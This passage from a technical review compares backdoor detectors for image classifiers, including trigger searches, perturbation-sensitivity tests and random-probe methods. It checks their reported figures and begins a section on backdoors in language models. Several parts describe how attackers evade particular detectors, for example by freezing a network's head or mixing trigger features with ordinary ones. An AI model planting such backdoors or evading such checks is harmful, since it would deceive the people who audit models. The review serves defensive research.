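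FeatureRE no longer requires the trigger to be a fixed pattern or to cover a small area. It still assumes that the average change to the pixels is small and that a few features carry the backdoor's effect regardless of the rest of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues targeted the second assumption by training models to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, which reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65 percent. These models were also less accurate on clean images, at 87.4 percent compared with 94.3 percent for an ordinary patch backdoor.

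### A learned transformation between input spaces

A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern but let the search choose where to apply them. They define an image with a trigger as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big).$$

The function $\phi$ translates the image from pixels into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back. If $\phi$ does nothing, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. The hope is that even a filter or a warp is a fixed pattern in some representation. Two neural networks, one for each direction, learn the translation during the search.

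UNICORN limits this flexible search in four ways. Translating an image into the new representation and back has to return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10 percent of the new representation. The altered image has to stay visually close to the original, scoring at least 0.85 on a standard similarity measure where identical images score 1. The search also has to find a small set of internal features that produce the target class whatever the other features are, much as in FeatureRE. UNICORN therefore still assumes that the trigger is small and fixed in some representation, though not necessarily in pixels.

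Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN with eight attacks and nine network designs. The recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60 percent. The lowest figure for any combination was 82.29 percent. On one of the designs they also ran the older searches (all figures are success rates of the recovered trigger, in percent):

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
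| Patch | 92.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Faint blended picture | 90.8 | 88.2 | 99.7 |
| Faint wave pattern | 89.7 | 91.3 | 99.2 |
| Colour filter (average of three) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 96.2 |
| Warp | 61.9 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Coarser colour levels | 55.8 | 59.8 | 99.3 |

The patch searches did better here than K-Arm's results on filters suggest. For the faint patterns, they found substitutes that worked about as well as recovered patches. Even for filters and warps, they found patterns that diverted more than half of the images. Such patterns might help with repairing a network, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it is backdoored.

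The 95.60 percent was measured only on models that had a backdoor, so it is not a detection rate either. A search that can redraw the whole image also has more ways to succeed on a clean class. The constraint on internal features seems to limit this. Without it, the average success rate on one network design fell from 94.25 to 64.56 percent, and even for the plain patch it fell from 98.95 to 68.08 percent. The attack on FeatureRE was built to break an assumption that UNICORN also relies on, so it would probably weaken UNICORN too.

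UNICORN can also search for backdoors in an image encoder, a network that outputs a vector of features for other people's classifiers. An encoder has no classes, so the defender needs another hint, a reference image of whatever the attacker may want inputs to resemble. With one reference image per target, the recovered patches succeeded 97.0 percent of the time in classifiers built on the encoder, compared with 97.9 percent for the planted patch.

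These tests are several years old, and all nine network designs were convolutional. Both methods split the network at the last convolutional layer, so for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles, the defender would have to split it elsewhere. Reese and colleagues still based their 2026 assessment of UNICORN on the 95.60 percent from 2023. A more recent search, *InverTune* (2025), works on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and places matching ones close together. The search optimises a mask and a pattern directly in that vector space, usually for a few hundred steps. *InverTune* claims that the mask and pattern can reconstruct scattered triggers and even transformations of the whole image. For a warp, they can only reconstruct a functional trigger, because a fixed pattern cannot move the contents of different images as a warp does.

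### Whether people recognise the reconstructed trigger

A high success rate leaves open whether the recovered pattern resembles the planted one. In 2023, Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested the resemblance by showing reconstructions to people. They planted 12 backdoors in one network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

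- Four had a patch as the trigger (a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry), which could appear anywhere in the image.
- Four had a style (jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain). An algorithm redrew the whole photograph in the colours and textures of a sample picture.
- Four had a natural feature, meaning an object that was already in the photograph (a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut). Here the attacker only changes labels, for example to "cicada" wherever there is a fork.

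Two of the patches and two of the styles each worked on only one source class. For example, the green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but had no effect on other images.

The defender had a much easier task than in a scan. Casper and colleagues told every method the target class, and the methods that alter existing images also worked on images from the correct source class. For style triggers, they let the mask of one method, TABOR, cover the whole image, which amounts to a hint about the trigger family. None of the methods had to decide whether the network was backdoored. Each produced 100 pictures per backdoor and kept the ten with the lowest loss.

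For each method, 100 people looked at the ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for each type of trigger.

| Method | What it produces | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
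| TABOR | Neural Cleanse patch with extra penalties | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | Image made of waves that excites neurons linked to the target class | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target neuron, Fourier | The same for the target class's output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | Image drawn by a small network that excites neurons linked to the target class | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
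| Target neuron, CPPN | The same for the target class's output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | Patch that works in random positions | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | Patch from an image generator with altered internal values | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | Patches from a retrained image generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | Real photographs that resemble a synthetic patch | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
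| All nine together | | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Backdoor strength doesn't explain these scores. The natural features had attack success rates of only 31 to 43 percent, compared with 82 to 100 percent for the styles. Yet three methods made the natural features recognisable to most people, and no method did so for the styles. Those three methods are all restricted in the images they can produce. An image generator trained on photographs produces things that look like objects, and SNAFUE can only return real photographs. When the trigger is an object, this restriction amounts to a correct guess about the trigger family.

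Recognition also varied widely among triggers of the same type, which the averages don't show. The smiley emoji was recognised by 97 percent of those who saw the CPPN picture for the target class, but only 1 percent recognised the strawberry from a picture made by the same method. That is far below chance, so the strawberry picture must have looked more like one of the wrong answers. A defender without a list of answers would have no warning that the picture was misleading.

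One reason for the poor results with styles is that four of the methods can only paste something into part of the image, but this can't be the whole reason, because the feature visualisations fill the entire image and did hardly better. A style is a way of redrawing an existing image, so a picture made from nothing may not show it in a form that people can match to a sample. TABOR, the one method adjusted for styles, had the highest average on them, but it scored just 3 percent for wood grain. UNICORN's success with filters suggests that a search can at least find a working substitute for a simple change to the whole image, though its success rates don't measure whether people could name the filter from the result.

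Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, measuring how confidently it matched each reconstruction to the right answer. Its average confidence was between 6 and 21 percent, depending on the method, so CLIP would have missed most of what people recognised.

They also tested a hint that few defenders have, an image that contains the trigger. They gave such images to 16 methods that highlight the pixels behind a model's decision. Most of the methods struggled to locate a patch better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the model.

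### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network. Entrants had to beat the 49 percent that people had reached with all nine methods together. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of RFLA-Gen, which penalises patches that look like the target class. MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*, ranks three other entries behind it. Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method made each of the patches and natural features recognisable, but the styles remained unsolved.

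A further challenge gave entrants no answer options, which made it closer to a real investigation. The network contained four more backdoors with secret triggers. Entrants knew that each trigger was a natural feature and knew its target class, and they had one guess.

| Target class | Trigger | Attack success rate (%) | Correct guesses out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24.2 | 5 |
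| Drum | Carrot | 32.2 | 3 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 17.6 | 4 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40.0 | 3 |

For the drum class, two entrants wrongly proposed a barrel and a basket as the trigger, and for the punching bag class, one proposed boxing gloves. These objects resemble the target class or are associated with it. A search for whatever raises the "drum" score will naturally find drum-like objects. Tagade and Rumbelow, who guessed three triggers correctly, found that directly maximising the class score tended to hide the planted trigger behind such ordinary features.

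Two entries identified all four triggers, and both compared the suspect network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, uses words instead of generating images. A language model suggested words similar to the ImageNet classes. CLIP turns each word into a vector, and a trained linear layer translates that vector into a direction in the suspect network's internal features. The gradient shows how strongly a step in that direction would raise the target class's score. Nicolson repeated the calculation on an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked the words by the difference, so that features of a normal drum largely cancel out. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that the backdoored network confused with the target more than a clean network did.

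Five entries are too few to prove that the clean network made the difference, but having one does address the mistake behind the barrel and the boxing gloves. Some defenders may lack this hint. Clean ImageNet networks are freely available, but a company that has bought a custom model may have nothing to compare it with. TextCAVs also needs a trigger that can be named, such as a fork, which rules out arbitrary patterns of pixels.

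### How many clean images the search needs

With only one clean image, the search can find an ordinary adversarial perturbation that works on that image alone. Each additional image makes this less likely.

Defenders in these experiments commonly get ten clean samples per class, as in FeatureRE and UNICORN. That is 100 images for CIFAR-10, but it would be 10,000 for a dataset with 1,000 classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues varied the number between 1 and 100 per class. FeatureRE's accuracy was stable above ten samples per class, but below ten it fell considerably, which they attribute to overfitting.

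Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, showed in 2023 that the search itself can make do with one image. Their method, SmoothInv, relies on a known property of classifiers that resist adversarial perturbations. If someone follows the gradient of such a classifier towards a class, recognisable features of that class appear in the image, whereas an ordinary classifier yields something like noise. A backdoored model has learned the trigger as a feature of the target class, so the trigger should appear too. Backdoored models are not normally robust, but averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an image creates a robust version without any retraining:

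$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(T(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

Here $F(\cdot)$ gives the suspect model's probabilities for each class, and each $\delta_i$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. $T$ is either a denoiser, which removes much of the noise before the model processes the image, or nothing at all. The search then goes like this:

1. Start from one clean image $x$ with a perturbation $p$ of zero.
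2. Make 40 noisy copies of $x+p$ and average the model's probabilities over them.
3. Compute the gradient of the averaged probability for the target class, and change $p$ by a small step that raises it.
4. If the 2-norm of $p$ exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, scale it back. Return to step 2, for 400 steps in total.

There is no mask and no penalty to balance against the loss. Sun and Kolter tried the method on four backdoored classifiers, telling it the target class. They then added the perturbation found on one image to other images and measured how often it worked, as an average over ten starting images (in percent):

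| Planted trigger | Classes | Planted trigger's success | Neural Cleanse | Gradient steps without smoothing | SmoothInv without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on the main object | 38 | 100.0 | 12.2 | 36.0 | 88.0 |
| Square of 30 by 30 pixels | 2 | 54.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 1,000 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 99.5 |
| Single pixel | 1,000 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

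Smoothing made the largest difference for the polygon. For the two tiny triggers, plain gradient steps already reached about 84 percent, so most of the advantage over Neural Cleanse there must come from something else, perhaps from dropping the mask and its penalty. Success rates were lower with the denoiser in all four cases, so it was unnecessary.

Several perturbations also resembled the planted triggers. For the polygon, a green patch appeared on the main object, where the attacker had put the original. For the two tiny triggers, bright pixels appeared in the top-left corner, which was the correct location. For the square, SmoothInv produced small spots in some of the right colours, but their position varied between images.

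To find an unknown target class, Sun and Kolter run the search for every class and test each perturbation on other clean images. They can't compare the perturbations' sizes as Neural Cleanse does, because $\epsilon$ is the same for all classes. On all four classifiers, within a suitable range of $\epsilon$, only the perturbation for the true target worked well on other images. This check takes a lot of computation. With 40 copies and 400 steps, one search takes 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes through the network, and Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and $\epsilon$. Running all eight for 1,000 classes would take 128 million passes in each direction, although they found that ten copies were usually enough.

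The check also requires more than one clean image. A single image is enough to produce a perturbation, but the defender needs others to choose between the eight settings and to see whether the result transfers. The starting image may not have to be a photograph. For the nine-pixel trigger, searches that started from an all-white image and an all-black one both produced perturbations that succeeded on 100 percent of images. But the backdoor must work on the starting image. If the trigger only diverts certain source classes, as the polygon did, a defender with one photograph of the wrong class may find nothing.

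Sun and Kolter also built backdoors to defeat SmoothInv. One used a trigger made of random noise, which stopped working after denoising, but SmoothInv without the denoiser still found perturbations with success rates of 65 percent at $\epsilon = 10$ and 91 percent at $\epsilon = 20$. For another, they trained the model to classify triggered images correctly when noise was added, so that smoothing would hide the backdoor. SmoothInv still recovered perturbations that worked on 89 percent of images.

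All these triggers were patches or single pixels, so the experiments do not show whether one image is enough for a filter or a warp. A filter that changes every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 has a 2-norm of about 39, well above the limits of 5 and 10 in the main tests. A norm that large does not necessarily prevent detection, because SmoothInv found a working substitute for the polygon within those limits even though the polygon's average norm was 47.5.

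## Experiments that measure sensitivity to perturbation instead of searching for a trigger

Trigger searches must assume something about the trigger, and most have to be repeated for every possible target class. A defender could avoid both if planting a backdoor made a model easier to fool in general. They could then attack the model with ordinary adversarial perturbations and flag it if its accuracy fell by an unusually large amount.

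*Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) explains why sensitivity to perturbation might reveal a backdoor. A network that classifies a 7 with a white square as a 4 has to extend the region it assigns to 4s towards the ordinary 7s. The ordinary 7s are then closer to a class boundary, so a smaller change carries them across. But the boundary may have moved closer only in the direction of the trigger, and an attack that changes every pixel slightly does not move the image in that direction.

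How sensitive a backdoored model is to perturbations other than the trigger seems to depend on the trigger's size. In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a trigger blended into the images at 10 percent strength, then added weak random noise to ordinary images. When the trigger covered the whole image, the noise made the network misclassify 67.8 percent of them. The figure was 6.4 percent for a trigger of 16 by 16 pixels, 1.4 percent for 4 by 4 and 0.24 percent for 2 by 2, compared with 0.2 percent for a network without a backdoor. An optimised perturbation is a stronger test than random noise, but these results suggest that a small trigger may add little general sensitivity for a defender to measure.

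### Attack to Defend

Fares and Nandakumar built their detector, Attack to Defend, on this hypothesis. They measure a model's sensitivity as the share of its accuracy that it loses under attack:

$$S(M,\epsilon) = \frac{A_C(M) - A_R(M,\epsilon)}{A_C(M)}$$

Here $A_C$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on clean images, and $A_R$ is its accuracy on the same images after perturbations of size up to $\epsilon$. A model that classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly but only 27 of the perturbed ones has a sensitivity of (90 − 27)/90, or 0.7. Dividing by the clean accuracy keeps a model with low clean accuracy from looking robust only because it had little accuracy to lose.

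The defender doesn't attack the suspect directly. Instead they attack a model of their own and rely on the fact that perturbations made for one network often fool another:

1. Train a reference model on the clean dataset, which is 2 percent of the size of the training data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). Its design need not match the suspect's.
2. Take some of these images and perturb them by projected gradient descent against the reference model, with a range of limits $\epsilon$.
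3. Find the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the reference model's sensitivity is almost 1, for example 0.99.
4. Give the suspect the clean images and the images perturbed at this $\epsilon$, and calculate its sensitivity from the answers.
5. Flag the suspect if its sensitivity reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually between 0.6 and 0.7.

The suspect model only has to return class labels. With 100 images, the test takes 200 queries, regardless of the number of classes. According to the *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* (2024), preparation takes about 13 minutes per dataset and testing takes a few seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took 511 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 and 1,616 seconds on the 43-class traffic sign dataset.

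Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 clean models for each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They also used four poisoning methods on the digits and seven on the other datasets, training 50 backdoored models for each of two simple methods and 20 for each of the more elaborate ones. In two of the seven methods, the attacker leaves all labels correct and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. All figures are percentages except the AUC, and the last three columns are for Attack to Defend.

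| Planted trigger | Accuracy: Neural Cleanse | Accuracy: Cassandra | Accuracy: Attack to Defend | True detections | False detections | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 74 | 91 | 93 | 92.8 | 6.8 | 0.896 |
| Faint blended picture | 66 | 85 | 86.6 | 80 | 6.8 | 0.877 |
| Warp | 70 | 57.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.969 |
| Visible pattern, different for each image | 70 | 62 | 95 | 90 | 0 | 0.862 |
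| Fixed pattern, labels correct | 50 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Faint waves, labels correct | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 50 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.000 |

Across all 18 combinations of dataset and poisoning method, the average accuracy was 97 percent for Attack to Defend, 73 percent for Cassandra and 70 percent for Neural Cleanse. Attack to Defend also worked on chest X-rays with only two classes, where comparing classes is of little use. Its accuracy there ranged from 80 to 100 percent, depending on the trigger.

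### How far to trust the figures

The accuracy figures depend on a threshold chosen with knowledge of which models are clean. Fares and Nandakumar may even have chosen it separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. All the CIFAR-10 models have the same design, so a single threshold applied to the same clean models would give the same false detection rate in every row. The rate is 6.8 percent in two rows and zero in the other five, so either the threshold or the set of clean models must have changed.

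The AUCs also contradict the detection rates. If a threshold catches every model backdoored with a warp and flags no clean one, then every backdoored model scores above every clean one and the AUC must be 1, but the table lists 0.969. For visible patterns that differ between images, 90 percent of the backdoored models outscored all the clean ones, so the AUC cannot be below 0.90, but it is 0.862. The same mismatch occurs once on the digits (0.963 with perfect detection) and once on the traffic signs (0.999). Averaging the figures over five runs can't explain it, because each run's AUC must be at least as high as its detection rate at zero false detections. The experimental details in the *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* don't explain it either. Perhaps the AUCs and the detection rates come from different runs or different sets of models. Even the lowest AUC is far above chance,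 so the basic finding probably holds, but "100 percent" should not be taken literally.

The advantage over Neural Cleanse is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models too, and it classified 95.0 percent of them correctly for patches, compared with 74 percent in the table. For a label-preserving attack of the same type as the fixed pattern in the table, it classified 94.2 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent in the table. Fares and Nandakumar tried to keep each method's settings the same across datasets, which may have put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage.

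Heavy poisoning may have made the backdoors easier to detect. For most attacks, Fares and Nandakumar drew the share of poisoned training images at random between 5 and 50 percent. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that "over-poisoning" makes a backdoor more robust but also more detectable. An attacker worried about detection would keep the share near 5 percent or lower.

### What the perturbations exploit

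Fares and Nandakumar tested whether adversarial perturbations use the backdoor by comparing how a patch trigger and an adversarial perturbation change a network's activations. They recorded the 10,000 neurons whose activations changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and the 10,000 that changed most when they perturbed the same image adversarially. They then measured the overlap between the two sets. The overlap tended to be larger in backdoored models than in clean ones, although how clearly the two groups separated depended on the network design and the attack.

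This supports the hypothesis for attacks computed on the suspect model itself. The detector, however, uses perturbations computed on a clean reference model, where the optimiser has no backdoor to find. If the explanation is right, a backdoor must also make a model more sensitive to perturbations not tailored to that model, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment with random noise.

The perturbations are also large. On CIFAR-10 the chosen limit was 0.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a black pixel almost white. The limit is this high partly because the reference model has memorised its training images and classifies them all correctly, and the defender has to make it misclassify nearly all of them. Stopping when the reference model's sensitivity reached 0.8 lowered the limit to 0.2 and reduced accuracy from 94.5 to 89.6 percent, so much of the signal remains at a more usual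 perturbation size.

Access to the weights did not improve accuracy. In a white-box version, the defender attacks the suspect network directly and averages its sensitivity over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. Average accuracy was about 95 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97 percent on the traffic signs, both about a percentage point below the black-box version. A hint this strong usually helps, and its failure to do so here suggests that the transferred perturbations measure something other than the distance to the nearest class boundary.

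The number and source of the clean images matter more. Fares and Nandakumar recommend attacking at least 100 images. With 50, accuracy dropped from 96.9 to 77.5 percent on traffic signs but hardly changed on CIFAR-10. With a reference model trained on 5 percent of the data, 50 images were enough for both datasets. In the main experiments, the clean images came from the suspect model's training set, which the buyer of a model may not have. With images from outside that set, accuracy fell from 93 to 85 percent for patches on CIFAR-10 and from 95 to 80 percent for label-preserving patterns on traffic signs. Most other results changed little.

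### When clean models differ in robustness

High sensitivity is suspicious only if clean models rarely show it. The clean models in each main comparison had the same design and were trained on the same full dataset. A clean model from elsewhere might be sensitive for other reasons, such as a small training set, and Attack to Defend could mistake this for a backdoor. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. They tested BARBIE, a detector that looks for anomalies in a network's last layers, and it flagged 59 percent of their clean models. They attribute this to the variety of those models.

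Some evidence suggests that one threshold can work for different architectures. Fares and Nandakumar used a convolutional reference model to test ten clean and ten backdoored vision transformers trained on ImageNet. All the backdoored transformers had a sensitivity above 0.7, and the clean ones had much lower values. But the ten clean transformers were again similar to one another.

A backdoored model that is unusually robust poses the opposite problem. Fares and Nandakumar trained models to resist perturbations of up to 0.0314, then planted the backdoor. The detector still caught between 90 and 100 percent of these models on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but it flagged 16 and 14 percent of the clean models, compared with 6.8 and 5.2 percent for the same triggers in the main experiment. Planting the backdoor last may have undone some of the robustness, so these results don't show that the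 detector works on models that are still robust.

They therefore also tried to train for accuracy, the backdoor and robustness at once, but the attack success rate dropped substantially. They attribute the drop to conflicting goals, because backdoor training pushes altered images towards the target class and robust training pushes them back. This conflict is avoidable for many triggers. A white square changes some pixels by as much as 1, so a network can ignore every change below 0.0314 and still respond to the square. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, report a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, which would make a network that resists adversarial perturbations easier to backdoor. One failed attempt by developers to evade their own detector is weak evidence that attackers cannot evade it.

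Attack to Defend doesn't identify the target class or the trigger, but knowing that a model is backdoored can make a trigger search more useful. Fares and Nandakumar took nine backdoored models that Neural Cleanse had failed to flag. Once they knew the models were backdoored, they retrained them using the most anomalous patch from Neural Cleanse, even though it had fallen below the detection threshold. This reduced the planted trigger's success rate from 94 to 10 percent, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points.

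### Learning from labelled models

Another way to decide what counts as abnormal is to collect many models that are known to be clean or backdoored and train a classifier to tell them apart. Cassandra does this with adversarial attacks. The defender needs the suspect's weights and a few clean images, and computes universal perturbations that fool it on at least 80 percent of images, once with a limit on the infinity norm and once on the 2-norm. For each perturbation they record three things:

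- the window of 50 by 50 pixels with the largest changes, which may hint at the trigger's shape
- a summary of the whole perturbation from a network trained to recognise photographs
- the attack difficulty, which is the perturbation's 1-norm divided by the share of images it fools

A classifier trained on labelled models turns these measurements into a probability that the suspect model is backdoored. Zhang and colleagues report more than 92 percent accuracy on collections of up to 1,000 models. To find the target class of a flagged model, they attack it once towards each class and look for one with unusually low difficulty.

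Cassandra's training collection can replace hints about the particular backdoor only to the extent that it contains similar backdoors. In Fares and Nandakumar's tests on traffic sign models, Cassandra's accuracy was 92.5 to 99 percent for patches, blended pictures and warps, but 50 percent, no better than guessing, for the other four attacks. They attribute the poor results to a lack of stealthy attacks in the training collection.

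Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also learn from labelled models but do not attack the suspect. They optimise a handful of artificial images $z_1, \dots, z_M$ so that a network's answers to them reveal whether it is backdoored:

$$\min_{z,h} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1), \dots, f_n(z_M)\big),\, c_n\Big) + \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{M} R(z_m)$$

The $f_n$ are the labelled models, $c_n$ records whether model $n$ is backdoored, and $h$ is a simple classifier that takes the class scores for all $M$ images as input. The term $R$ penalises rough images. The optimiser adjusts the images and the classifier together. Gradient descent produces both these patterns and adversarial perturbations, but the patterns aren't adversarial because the formula doesn't reward a wrong answer from $f_n$.

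Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 models for each dataset and design, half of them backdoored with a small patch that diverted one source class to one target class. They tested on triggers not in the training collection. With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on the digits and CIFAR-10, and between 0.90 and 0.96 on traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet. Their adaptation of Neural Cleanse reached 0.94 on the digits, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on one group of traffic sign models, even though they gave it the trigger's size. Testing a traffic sign model took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for Neural Cleanse.

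On the digits, a classifier given only a model's outputs for a single image of random noise achieved 0.94. So with enough labelled models of the same kind, even an arbitrary input can reveal a backdoor. On the harder datasets, noise reached at most 0.68, and optimisation raised the score.

At test time the defender needs no clean images, weights or target class. The work is in building the collection of models beforehand, and these have to resemble the suspect model. When Kolouri and colleagues trained the patterns on 7 by 7 triggers and tested them on 5 by 5 triggers, the AUC was 0.83. Fares and Nandakumar measured a detection accuracy of 62.3 percent for patches on CIFAR-10 and less than 50 percent for warps on the traffic signs. Kolouri and colleagues also confirmed that an attacker who has the patterns and the classifier can train a model to pass the test.

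### Attacks that see only labels

AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, runs an adversarial attack on the suspect model itself, using only its predicted labels. Unlike Attack to Defend, it examines the shape of the perturbations rather than their success. It needs 40 clean images per class and has to test each class as a possible target.

To test a class for a backdoor, the defender takes an image from another class and searches for a perturbation with a small 1-norm that makes the network assign the image to the tested class. If that class has a backdoor with a small trigger, the perturbation should concentrate on the trigger's pixels. Guo and colleagues prove this for a linear model, in which the weights on all other pixels become negligible as the number of poisoned examples grows. For deep networks, they rely on experiments.

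Without scores, a small change to the image usually leaves the label the same and reveals nothing about the slope. Guo and colleagues get round this by first blending the image with one from the candidate class until it lies on the boundary, where small changes do alter the label. They then estimate the gradient from random changes $u_i$, as in other black-box searches, but with signs in place of differences in loss:

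$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, u_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the model assigns the changed image to the candidate class and −1 if it doesn't. Each estimate uses 200 random changes.

The defender scales every perturbation to a total of 1 and records its largest single value, the peak. In a trial on CIFAR-10, 47 percent of the peaks for a backdoored class were no higher than those for clean classes, so one image is not enough to identify a backdoored class. If images were independent, the chance that six images would all fail to produce a higher peak is $0.47^6$, about 1 percent. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak among the 40 images from each of the other classes, adds these peaks together, and applies the outlier test of Neural Cleanse with a threshold of 4 instead of 2. Guo and colleagues chose this threshold on a separate set of clean and backdoored models, so AEVA also depends partly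 on reference models.

The AEVA paper tested 240 clean and 240 backdoored models on each of three datasets, counting a backdoored model as detected only if AEVA flagged the right class and no other. AEVA detected 91.7 percent of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 96.7 percent on the two larger datasets. It also correctly classified at least 95.4 percent of the clean models. Neural Cleanse, which had full access to the weights, did about as well.

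The drawback is the number of queries. With ten classes, the defender has to perturb 360 images for each candidate target class, or 3,600 in total, which takes 720,000 queries for one gradient estimate per image. With the 200 classes of the largest dataset, it would take 318 million. Knowing the target class would cut that number by a factor of 200, not counting any searches run for comparison. Using images from fewer classes also reduces the number of queries, and eight classes out of 200 were still enough in most cases.

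AEVA also depends on an assumption about the trigger family, because large triggers spread the perturbation over many pixels and lower the peak. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, it worked only with triggers smaller than 14 by 14. Several small triggers for the same class have a similar effect. With three, accuracy fell to 48.3 percent, but summing the five largest values instead of using only the peak raised it to 88.3 percent.

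### Probing the head with random numbers

The method that Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, HTell, involves no attack and no images from the suspect's task. It splits the network in two, much as FeatureRE does, but skips the part that computes features (the backbone) and feeds lists of random numbers straight into the part that scores the classes (the head). If the backdoor has enlarged the region of features that belong to the target class, an unusual share of the random lists should land there. For each class $i$ the defender averages its probability over $N$ lists:

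$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}$$

They flag the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and take that class as the target. (For one network design, Yu and colleagues use the root of the summed squares instead of the average.)

On 4,850 models backdoored with many kinds of triggers, HTell found 99.03 percent of the backdoors and their target classes. It flagged 2.11 percent of 426 clean models and took 13 milliseconds per model. Light poisoning made detection somewhat harder in a separate test with patches, where HTell detected all 48 models when 10 percent of the images were poisoned and 43 of 48 when 1 percent were. For attacks without a single target class, a variant compares all the averages with those of known clean models.

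HTell uses no data, but it does use reference models. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to set the threshold and choose the distribution of the random numbers for each network design. This choice matters a great deal. For one design, the wrong distribution reduced the detection rate from 98.1 to 57.1 percent. A defender with an unfamiliar design would have to train new models first. Without a trusted set, they can still rank a collection of models by their highest average. In CIFAR-10 collections of 10 backdoored and 100 clean models, the average precision of this ranking was between 91 and 100 percent, depending on the design. (Average precision is high when the backdoored models are near the top of the list.)

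Adversarial methods seem to depend more on clean images. Yu and colleagues also tested DF-TND, which measures how easily adversarial perturbations can push an input into each class, but starts from noise instead of images. It detected 7 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance. Guo and colleagues had tested DL-TND, a version of the same detector that uses a limited number of clean images, and it classified at least 98 percent of models correctly for every attack they tried. Yu and colleagues used a wider range of attacks, so the lack of images may not explain the whole difference.

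An attacker who knows about HTell can easily evade it by training a clean model, freezing its head and planting the backdoor in the backbone alone. HTell then detected only 10.7 percent of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 percent on the traffic signs, while the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When Yu and colleagues fed the random numbers into the network one block earlier, HTell detected 92.1 and 89.3 percent. An attacker could presumably freeze that block too, but freezing more of the network leaves less of it in which to plant a backdoor.

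## Experiments on language models, where the target is a text

The classifiers and object detectors described so far choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas a large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A backdoor can make the model write a particular sentence, refuse to translate or put security holes into code, so the defender often has no list of possible targets to check. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ different seven-token targets.

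Triggers are also more varied, and can be a rare string, an ordinary phrase, two phrases that work only in combination, or a topic that users can raise in countless wordings. Several detection methods do work, but each needs the target or the trigger to take a certain form. Reese and colleagues are therefore probably too pessimistic in concluding that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

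### Searching over mixtures of words

A search on images can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but a search on text can't make a similarly small change because there are no intermediate steps between words such as "seriously" and "honestly". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient shows how to change those numbers, but the result is rarely the embedding of an actual token.

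DBS, a 2022 method from some of the developers of K-Arm, lets each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary $V$:

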